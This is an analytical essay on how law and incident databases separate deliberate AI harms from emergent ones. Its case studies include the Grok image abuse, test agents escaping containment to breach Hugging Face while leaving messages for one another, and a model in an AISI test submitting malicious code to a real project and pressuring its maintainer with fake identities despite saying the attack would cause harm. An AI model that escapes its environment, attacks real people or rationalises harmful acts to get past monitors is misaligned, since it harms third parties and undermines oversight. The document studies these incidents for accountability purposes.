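But X decided to offer an image editor inside a social network, where users could find photos of strangers and immediately publish altered versions. X could have discovered the problem before release by testing a few obvious requests. This harm was therefore much easier to foresee than that of the GPT-4o update, where OpenAI would have had to notice a gradual change in the model's manner.

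X then restricted image creation and editing through the Grok account to paying subscribers. Critics called this "monetizing abuse", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. X knew by then what people were doing with the tool, and it was now selling access to it. If X still let subscribers make illegal images, this period fits the definition of deliberate exploitation much better than the original release does. A defender of X could argue that paying customers are easier to identify and that the limit reduced the number of people who could make the images. The restriction may also have been a stopgap while engineers built a filter.

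In mid-January, X announced that it had blocked Grok from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The block applied to subscribers too, but only in places where such images are illegal. X used geolocation to enforce the block, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*. X chose not to apply the available filter in other places, so it could hardly claim that any later harm there was unforeseen.

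Regulators have mostly examined what X did rather than what it intended. The British regulator Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into X on 12 January and kept it open after welcoming the company's new measures three days later. According to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026), one question is whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to its service. Investigators can answer that from dated documents, without deciding whether anyone at X wanted Grok to undress people. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

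Ofcom was still publishing updates on its investigation in October, nine months after opening it. In the EU, Vergnolle wrote on 3 December that the European Commission's investigation was a test of whether Europe could enforce its existing rules for online platforms. Regulators don't have to argue about motive under effects-based rules, but these investigations have still been slow, and in the meantime X decided for itself which images to block and where.

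The new European ban on AI systems that make such images took effect that week. The ban covers foreseeable output, so X could hardly defend an unfiltered Grok after the events of January.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The test environment was supposed to be closed to the internet, and OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they inferred that it might hold the answers to the test. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the intruder took tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend.

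In *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face described the intruder as an autonomous AI agent system but could not say whose it was. Five days later, OpenAI identified the intruder as its own models. Fortune (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the models had no malicious intent and were trying to complete a task.

OpenAI had received several warnings. OpenAI's technical report gives these dates:

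| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team notices an agent leaving messages for other agents, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and staff trace it to a hacking test but advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of a software server, and shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the hacking tests after making fixes |
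| 8 July | Agents start using a different weakness to reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI informs Hugging Face and begins containment |

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. It also says that in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand that the agents were communicating with one another, or why this mattered.

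OpenAI accepted most of the first consequences voluntarily. OpenAI (2026) describes tighter controls on its research systems, help for Hugging Face's investigation, and an outside assessment by the AI safety research organisations METR and Redwood Research. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. A victim and a developer that need each other's help may both prefer cooperation to a lawsuit, but their agreement does not settle whether the public should hold OpenAI responsible.

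State attorneys general sued OpenAI in October over hacking as well as harm to children, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). In some of the suits, they also ask courts to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models share human values.

On 30 July, Anthropic reported three similar cases, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. It later counted four. The outside company that built the tests had connected them to the internet by mistake, while Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access. Anthropic then used Claude to review 9.2 million records of the models' activity and found no other cases as serious. Meta also disclosed that its agents had hacked companies during tests, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial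 intelligence*.

Responsibility is harder to assign in the Anthropic cases than in OpenAI's, because one company trained the model and another made the mistake with the internet connection. Fiona Phillips, a lawyer at Marks & Clerk, told the International Bar Association that governments lack the technical expertise and the awareness of what happens inside models that they need to hold developers to account. The dates in OpenAI's report are useful evidence, but outsiders have them largely because OpenAI published them.

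### Whether foreseeable design amounts to intent

OpenAI chose a test that asks models to carry out advanced attacks, reduced the models' tendency to refuse, and resumed testing two days after finding that agents had taken over a server. One view is that choices like these amount to intent, because a developer who picks a goal, rewards and limits that make a harm predictable has in effect chosen the harm. The states make a similar argument when they say that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable. Supporters can add that this view would stop companies from escaping liability by not looking for harms.

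The opposite view is that nobody had the required state of mind. The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires that a person knowingly or intentionally accessed a computer without permission. OpenAI's staff wanted the models to attack practice targets, and they did not connect their models to the break-in at Hugging Face until a week after it ended. The staff had nothing to gain from the break-in, because a model that steals the answers ruins the test.

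The second view is more convincing on intent, but OpenAI could still be at fault. Suppose the people who resumed the tests on 7 July thought there was a 5% chance that agents would escape and attack another company. They would not have intended an outcome they thought very unlikely, but they might have been reckless if the test results did not justify the risk. In OpenAI's favour, staff had fixed the weaknesses they knew about. But agents had already got past its controls in May and June, so another escape was a realistic possibility.

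Foreseeable harm from a product's design is better treated as evidence of intent than as a substitute for it. The evidence becomes stronger each time the harm recurs and the company turns down an easy fix. After the first week of January, it was practically certain that people would use an unfiltered Grok to digitally undress strangers, so anyone who knew this and kept it unfiltered was knowingly allowing the harm. Before OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update, some flattery was likely, but the company had no measurements showing that the update would make it so much worse.

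If the law treated every foreseeable harm as intended, it would not distinguish a developer that overlooked an obvious risk from one that set out to hurt people. Legislators would then lose the main reason for punishing deliberate exploitation more severely. They can avoid this by requiring developers to take reasonable care instead.

### Claude Mythos 5 and the real software project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had its own incident later in July. It tested seven models on a hacking challenge in a simulated network, and in 10 of the 122 runs, agents acted against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

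In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project. It then created fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

Unlike OpenAI, AISI had deliberately connected its tests to the open internet. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking and had not told the models to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear solvable only by going beyond the permitted methods. This mistake explains only part of the behaviour, because Mythos 5 also took unsanctioned actions in runs where it had the information it needed.

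AISI admits that it accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It also had a public warning on 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, four days before the unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests began on 25 July. That was enough time to pause the testing programme, though little time to redesign it. After AISI's monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

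In October, AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI had enabled internet access and disabled the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, and that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs. Both facts matter in assigning responsibility. AISI chose the conditions, but most of the other models it tested took no such action under them, so something about Mythos 5 must also have contributed.

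In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI investigated whether Mythos 5 had mistaken the maintainer for part of the simulation. They replayed the incident in a fully simulated environment, starting just before the model submitted the code. Agents on long tasks periodically summarise their work and continue from the summary. The researchers edited Mythos 5's summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue, and separately asked it whether the attack would do harm.

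With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. But even with 16 edits, it attacked in every trial. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 trials. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

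Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. The software project contained a file of instructions for Claude, and the model often inferred from this that the maintainer was an AI agent. A human programmer who uses Claude would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues think the evidence supports the hypothesis of "motivated reasoning", in which a model reaches the convenient conclusion that its plan is acceptable. They warn that this can mislead monitoring systems, because the stated reasoning makes a harmful action look justified.

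The experiments have limits. The researchers put the warning in the model's summary, whereas a real operator would usually put it in the instructions. Claude Opus 5.5, the one model that didn't attack, may have behaved better partly because it recognised more often that it was being tested.

If a person said when asked that an attack would hurt someone and then carried it out, a court would have little trouble finding that they acted knowingly. The model's answers, however, do not show what anyone at Anthropic or AISI knew in July. The findings matter more for future cases, because an organisation that now gives a similar model internet access without safeguards or monitoring can't plausibly call such an attack unforeseeable. AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

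### When an organisation knows and carries on

Emergent harm becomes deliberate exploitation when a company learns of it and carries on for gain. Applying this to real incidents requires deciding what counts as knowing, whose knowledge matters and how quickly the company must act.

A developer's general knowledge of a risk should not be enough to classify later harm as deliberate. Every large developer knows that chatbots can flatter people and that agents sometimes break rules, so almost every incident would qualify. That knowledge is a good reason to require testing, which is why OpenAI's lack of a release test for sycophancy looks careless.

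A specific warning should count for more, even if its meaning is unclear. The testers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off had not identified any harm, but somebody could have asked them what was wrong and tested for it. The alert on 27 June was more serious because staff traced it to agents doing something they were not supposed to do. Ignoring such a warning may be negligent or reckless. Calling it deliberate exploitation would require evidence that someone understood what was likely to happen and went ahead because it was profitable.

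Knowledge at OpenAI was divided. One team had seen agents leaving messages in May, the staff on call had dealt with the June alert, and the leaders responsible for incidents didn't grasp the significance of the messages in July. A court would conclude that OpenAI knew a great deal if it combined what all these people knew, but it might not find any one person who was fully informed. A fairer approach is to ask what the people who resumed the tests knew, and whether a careful company would have told them the rest. If so, OpenAI was at fault for not informing them, even though none of its staff chose the harm.

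The acceptable delay should depend on how severe the harm is and how easily the company can stop it. OpenAI began to correct the GPT-4o update on the day it recognised the problem. X took about two weeks from the start of January to block the images, and then only in some places. The Hugging Face intrusion was contained 23 days after the June alert at OpenAI. Texas gives companies 60 days to cure a violation of its AI law, which would have been long enough in all of these cases, even counting from the earliest event in each.

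A fixed period of that length makes little sense for an image tool that a company can switch off in an afternoon, especially when nobody can reliably delete the images afterwards. But immediate shutdown isn't always right. If a hospital learns that its diagnostic program misses one tumour in 500, switching it off overnight could lead to more missed tumours. The hospital may do better to keep it running while a second doctor checks the scans, which is defensible because the checks reduce the harm in the meantime. X's limit to subscribers would be defensible on the same grounds only if it greatly reduced the number of abusive images and X was working on a proper block.

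Measuring delay from the moment a company knows of a problem also gives companies with poor monitoring more time. AISI's monitoring detected the attack on the software project within three days, whereas OpenAI's agents were on the internet for 11 days before OpenAI detected them. A legislature could instead measure delay from when a careful company would have noticed, but treat failures before the company actually knew as negligence. It could then limit the penalties for deliberate exploitation to companies that knew, could have stopped, and continued because it was profitable.

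| | GPT-4o update | Grok's images | Hugging Face intrusion | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the goal? | OpenAI chose to reward user approval, and the states allege that it also wanted ChatGPT to be overly agreeable | Users asked for the images, using a tool X chose to offer | OpenAI set a hacking test, but no person chose Hugging Face as a target | AISI set a hacking challenge, but no person chose the real project as a target |
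| Who could have foreseen the harm? | OpenAI, which had discussed sycophancy but had no release test for it | X, by trying a few obvious requests | OpenAI, especially after the alerts in June and July | AISI, especially after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July |
| Who gained? | OpenAI, if flattery made people use ChatGPT more | The users who wanted the images, and X if the tool sold subscriptions | Nobody, although OpenAI avoided a longer pause in testing | Nobody |
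| What did the organisation do once it knew? | Withdrew the update within days, but retired some GPT-4o variants only in February 2026 | Limited the tool to subscribers, then blocked such images where they are illegal | Resumed tests two days after finding that agents had taken over a server, but began containment within a day of detecting the later activity | Stopped all runs within an hour of the alert |

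## How reliably incident records separate the two kinds

For most AI incidents, the public evidence is a handful of news articles. Researchers read the articles, or have a language model read them, and choose labels from a list. Legislators who want to know whether deliberate or emergent harm is more common have to rely on these labels. A court can demand better evidence, but only about a case that somebody has noticed and decided to pursue.

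### What "intentional" means in the MIT taxonomy

Perhaps the best-known labels for the causes of AI harm come from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and classified them in three ways:

| | First option | Second option | "Other" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | A human decision or action causes the risk | An AI system's decision or action causes it | It arises from interaction between people and AI, or the cause is unclear |
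| Intent | Intentional: an expected outcome of pursuing a goal | Unintentional: an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal | The source does not make the intent clear |
| Timing | Before deployment | After deployment | Both, or unclear |

They could classify 86% of the risks this way, and about 21% of those had their entity listed as "other". They acknowledge that the scheme is a simplification, since many risks arise from human decisions and AI behaviour together.

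"Intentional" here means an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, not legal intent. Suppose a carmaker calculates that its driver-assistance system will cause ten deaths a year and prevent forty. A coder could call the ten deaths intentional, but no prosecutor could show that killing people was the company's conscious object.

The MIT definition is closer to knowledge than to purpose, and it fits the hypothetical chatbot company well because the company expected lonely customers to overspend. But it doesn't specify whose goal counts. Someone classifying incidents would call a voice-cloning scam intentional because of the scammer's goal, regardless of what the software's developer expected.

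The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, shows MIT labels for 988 incidents. Software assigned them automatically.

| | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Intent: unintentional | 560 | 57% |
| Intent: intentional | 416 | 42% |
| Intent: other | 12 | 1% |
| Entity: AI | 699 | 71% |
| Entity: human | 281 | 28% |
| Entity: other | 8 | 1% |
| Timing: after deployment | 958 | 97% |
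| Timing: before deployment | 22 | 2% |
| Timing: other | 8 | 1% |

The 42% includes incidents whose labelled cause is an AI, so it can't be read as the share of harms that a person meant to cause. Only 289 incidents have a human or "other" cause, so even if all of them were intentional, at least 127 of the 416 must be labelled both "AI" and "intentional". One of the database's examples of an intentional risk is an AI that someone programmed to deceive, and a labeller could reasonably name either the AI or the programmer as its cause.

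The drop in "other" from 21% of risks to 1% of incidents is also odd. News articles about particular events may be clearer than general descriptions of risk, and the database uses a narrower definition of "other" that does not mention interaction. The software may also tend to choose a definite label. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which now covers 1,600 incidents, warns that nobody has yet completed a systematic study of whether its automatic labels are right.

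*RiskNet*, by Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), groups news reports, mostly in English and Chinese, into 54,386 incidents. It labels each incident as caused by a human or an AI, intentional or unintentional, and arising before or after deployment. These labels make eight causal types, with no "other" category. This simplifies counting, but a coder must choose one cause even when a person's decision and a model's behaviour both mattered.

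The language model that labelled the whole collection matched the experts' label for intent in about 78% of test cases. If that rate holds throughout, roughly 11,800 incidents have the wrong intent label. Zhang and colleagues recommend using the labels to study overall patterns but not to judge individual incidents.

### Who drove the harm

Allmendinger and colleagues instead sorted their 9,001 incidents by type of harm, using another part of the MIT scheme. They put 43% under malicious actors and misuse, and 13% under AI system safety, which includes unreliable systems and harm from several agents interacting. The remaining 44% fell into categories such as discrimination and privacy, which do not depend on intent. For example, a hiring program that rejects women counts as discrimination whether the employer intended that or failed to check for it.

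When a case could fit more than one category, the coders first had to ask whether a person or the AI system caused the harm. They classified the incident as misuse if a person deliberately used AI to harm others, and as misinformation or a safety failure if the system failed or misbehaved on its own. This rule easily separates a fraudster's fake video from a chatbot that invents a fact.

The rule helps much less when a company exploits its customers. The invented chatbot did not misbehave on its own, but the company used it to make money, not to hurt anyone. One coder might call the case targeted manipulation, which the scheme treats as misuse, while another might call it unsafe reliance on AI, which belongs to a different category.

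The coders also recorded whether someone had used the system for its intended purpose or misused it. Harm from a system's design counts as intended use. The chatbot case would get this label because the company sold the chatbot as a companion and customers used it as one. The shopping agents' overcharging would get the same label, so a regulator who looked only at this label could not tell the two invented cases apart.

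The instructions also barred coders from judging whether a misuse was reasonably foreseeable, because that is a legal question. This rule is sensible, since a news article rarely contains enough evidence to decide. But the 3,828 incidents in the misuse category can therefore include both abuses that no developer could have expected and abuses that an obvious test would have revealed.

In 1,706 of those incidents, or 45%, the records named no organisation that provided or deployed the system. A newspaper may report that fraudsters cloned a woman's voice but not know whose software they used, so nobody can investigate what the developer knew. Even when the records name the company, the label "misuse" may leave out its part in the harm. If fraudsters run deepfake advertisements on Facebook, the incident counts as misuse, whether or not Meta knew about the advertisements and kept the revenue.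 The 43% is therefore evidence of how often people use AI maliciously, but it doesn't show how often companies knowingly exploit their customers.

The mix of incidents also depends on what people report. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, examined 499 incidents involving AI that produces text, images, audio or video. Malicious use was the most common cause, accounting for 198 of them. An earlier study of 639 incidents involving many kinds of AI found that most harms were not malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, but warn that sensational and easily understood harms, such as deepfake impersonation, may be over-reported.

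The two databases that Li and colleagues used define an incident as a single event, so they tend to miss harm that builds up over months. Both invented cases, in which small losses add up over a year, might never appear in them.

### How far coders agree

Researchers often test labels by having two people code the same incidents separately. Simple agreement can be misleading, because two coders who guessed would still agree some of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

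kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders each call 40 of 100 incidents deliberate and 60 emergent, and they agree on 85. If they had assigned those labels at random, they would have agreed on 52% of the incidents on average:

0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52

kappa = (0.85 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.69

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

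Allmendinger and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to code every incident. On a sample of 100 incidents, its kappa against a human coder was 0.92 across the labels. They also compared it with a smaller Claude model and reported separate results for the type of risk, the people harmed, the level at which the harm arose, the providers and the deployers. They gave no separate figure for the label that distinguishes misuse from use within a system's purpose. The high scores for other labels are encouraging, but they don't show that coders agree on this one.

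Agreement between the two Claude models also does not show that they are accurate, because they read the same articles and may make similar mistakes. In one incident from 2023, Snapchat's chatbot posted a strange image to the app's Stories feature, and Snap blamed a software glitch. The coder quoted the word "glitch" as evidence of a system failure. Snap's explanation is plausible, but the instructions did not let the coder check it against anything other than the articles and database records. If every article repeats a company's mistaken explanation, both coders may accept it.

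In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 incidents involving children and found that people agreed less about the causes than about the harms. They measured agreement on 150 of the incidents with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. By convention, an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions, and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones.

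| Study | Label | Coders | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allmendinger and colleagues | Type of risk | Two AI models | Kappa 0.88–0.90 |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | Deployer | Two AI models | Kappa 0.66–0.84 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Causes, harms and risk levels | Two experts | Kappa 0.74 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Category of harm | Two researchers | Alpha 0.73 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Cause ("failure mode") | Two researchers | Alpha 0.67 |

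These figures are not strictly comparable, because the studies used different incidents and lists of labels. The experts in Zhang and colleagues' study also worked from labels that a language model had suggested, which may have made them more likely to agree.

Jiao and colleagues found that the distinction between improper and malicious use was one of those their coders agreed on least. This is the most worrying result for a regulator with separate rules for deliberate harm, because the distinction is close to the one between carelessness and intent. Jiao and colleagues coded 228 incidents as malicious use, but they describe all their findings about causes as provisional.

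Jiao and colleagues' coders also had to choose one main cause for each incident, the one closest to the harm. In 2025, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The coders recorded this as a reliability failure. Jiao and colleagues noted that nobody had confirmed the alarm before the police responded, but their count of causes leaves out that decision by the people running the system.

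Li and colleagues let coders choose several causes for each incident. When lawyers submitted court cases that a chatbot had invented, the coders recorded both the chatbot's false output and the lawyers' failure to check it. Recording both describes the incident better, but a regulator with separate rules for deliberate and emergent harm would still have to decide which rules applied.

Language models also have trouble telling the two kinds apart. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) used a model to sort risk descriptions into the seven MIT categories, and its labels matched the human ones 83% of the time. Many of the mismatches involved misuse or system safety. In one description, a system works perfectly but someone uses it for a purpose its creators did not intend. The model labelled this misuse, while the human coders had labelled it a safety problem. Rao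 and colleagues think many such mismatches are not really errors, because the categories overlap. That is a reasonable defence of the model, but the overlap is a problem for a law that gives the two categories different penalties.

### What companies have to report

Companies know more about their own incidents than journalists do, so mandatory reporting could improve the records. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the legal definitions of incidents that must be reported. The EU AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents". California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, requires reports of "critical safety incidents", and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act adopts California's definition.

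| | EU: serious incident | California: critical safety incident |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury after loss of control; a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, in some circumstances |
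| Deadline | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

California's fourth category applies only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. It can include near misses, whereas the EU definition mainly covers harm that has already happened.

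Neither definition depends on what the company wanted or knew. California's list partly distinguishes causes, since it separates the theft of model weights, which is deliberate, from losing control of a model, which is not. But it has no category for a company that knowingly exploits its users, and it covers deception only by the model. The chatbot company and the shopping firms would probably have nothing to report under either definition, because their customers lost small sums and nobody was hurt.

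A report could still help to prove later that a provider knew about a danger. Suppose a companion bot encourages a customer to attempt suicide, and its provider reports this to a regulator. The report shows that the provider knew about the danger from that day, though not why it designed the bot as it did. If similar harm follows and the provider has changed nothing, it will struggle to claim ignorance. Regulators could make reports more useful by asking when anyone at the company first noticed the problem, who heard about it and what they decided to do.

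These reports may not improve the public databases much. Allmendinger and colleagues note that providers of high-risk systems in the EU report serious incidents to the authorities, not to the public. Companies also disclose very little voluntarily. The same researchers matched 1,901 incidents to the filings that American-listed companies make for investors, and found that the companies had reported only 33 (1.7%). The law requires those filings to cover what matters to investors, so a company can leave out a harm that costs it nothing.

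### What sorting errors would cost

Suppose a regulator sorts 1,000 incidents, of which 400 are deliberate and 600 emergent, and classifies 85% of each kind correctly. That rate is invented, but it is slightly higher than the language models' accuracy in the studies by Zhang and Rao.

| | Labelled deliberate | Labelled emergent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really deliberate | 340 | 60 | 400 |
| Really emergent | 90 | 510 | 600 |
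| Total | 430 | 570 | 1,000 |

The regulator would conclude that 43% of incidents were deliberate, which is close to the true 40%, but 150 incidents would have the wrong label. If the law is stricter on deliberate harm, 60 deliberate cases avoid the stricter rule, and 90 of the 430 cases subject to it (21%) are emergent. If the law is stricter on emergent harm, those 90 cases avoid the stricter rule instead.

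The result is worse if deliberate harm is rare. If only 100 of the 1,000 incidents were deliberate and the regulator still classified 85% of each kind correctly, it would identify 85 deliberate incidents and mislabel 135 emergent ones as deliberate. Most of the companies facing the stricter rule would then face it by mistake.

When a company's own conduct is in question, errors are unlikely to be split this evenly between the two kinds. To call a harm deliberate, a regulator needs evidence that somebody at the company knew about it, such as a memo or a test result. The company holds that evidence and has little reason to volunteer it. Without it, a deliberate harm looks like an accident. The opposite mistake is less likely, because an accident seldom produces a memo in which managers discuss the harm and decide to profit from it.

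Suppose 400 of 1,000 incidents are deliberate and the rest are emergent, and the regulator recognises only 60% of the deliberate cases but 95% of the emergent ones. It would label 270 incidents deliberate, including 30 that are emergent, and miss 160 deliberate cases. Deliberate misuse would appear to account for 27% of incidents instead of 40%. Legislators who relied on that figure might decide that deliberate misuse was too rare to need its own rules.

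This reasoning applies less to third-party misuse, because the victims of a scam usually know that somebody meant to cheat them. A law can also reverse the companies' incentives. Rhode Island's H 8052, for example, would give developers a reason to blame users. Either way, the companies that hold the records have an interest in how the regulator interprets them.

### Logs, documents and the burden of proof

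One remedy is to require companies to keep better records. Sidhu and colleagues distinguish technical from organisational information. Technical logs can cover how people used a system, what its agents did, and how the agents' instructions or permissions changed. Organisational records can cover design changes after release, safeguards, assumptions about risk, and who approved what.

An investigator could reconstruct the bidding war from the shopping firms' technical logs alone, if both firms had kept them. But the chatbot company's technical logs would show only that its bot began to sound hurt, and the investigator would need the organisational records to find out why. A duty to keep only technical logs would therefore help more with emergent harm than with exploitation.

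Keeping a companion chatbot's logs for investigators also creates a privacy risk for the lonely customers the law is meant to protect, because the logs contain intimate conversations. Sidhu and colleagues add that the memory systems of current AI agents may not let investigators trace what happened when several agents interacted.

If companies have to record their reasons for each change, they may write something as bland as "improve engagement". It would be more useful to make them keep the measurements they relied on, such as the chatbot company's figures on lonely customers' spending.

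Regulators can also demand internal documents after an incident. This is the most direct way to learn what a company knew, and American states already have this power. But a document search can take months, and no regulator could do one for every incident in a database of thousands. Regulators would have to choose cases, and they might choose badly if they investigated only those that already looked deliberate.

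Random checks would help a regulator find out how reliable its labels are. In the example with uneven errors, the regulator labelled 730 incidents emergent, but 160 of them were deliberate. If it picked 50 of the 730 at random and obtained the internal documents, it would find about 11 deliberate cases on average, assuming the documents showed whether each incident was deliberate. That would be enough to show that the label "emergent" was often wrong.

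The most powerful remedy is to shift the burden of proof, so that a company has to show that it did not know about a harm. Suppose 90% of the companies in the deliberate cases fail to show this, as do 20% of those in the emergent cases, because their records are poor. The regulator then misses 40 deliberate cases instead of 160, but it treats 120 emergent cases as deliberate, up from 30. Many of these 120 would probably involve small firms, which have fewer staff to keep records.

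Whether this is a good trade depends on the penalty. If the company only has to repay its customers, wrongly presuming knowledge in 120 cases may be tolerable, since those customers did lose money. A punitive fine, or a prison sentence for a manager, is much harder to justify when the only evidence of guilt is that the company could not prove its innocence.

A narrower presumption would apply only if a company failed to keep legally required records or refused to hand them over. The EU's new product liability rules already do something similar when a manufacturer withholds evidence. A careful company could avoid the presumption by keeping its records, and companies would gain less by destroying a damaging memo. The presumption would still not apply to a company that never measured the harm, unless the law also required testing.
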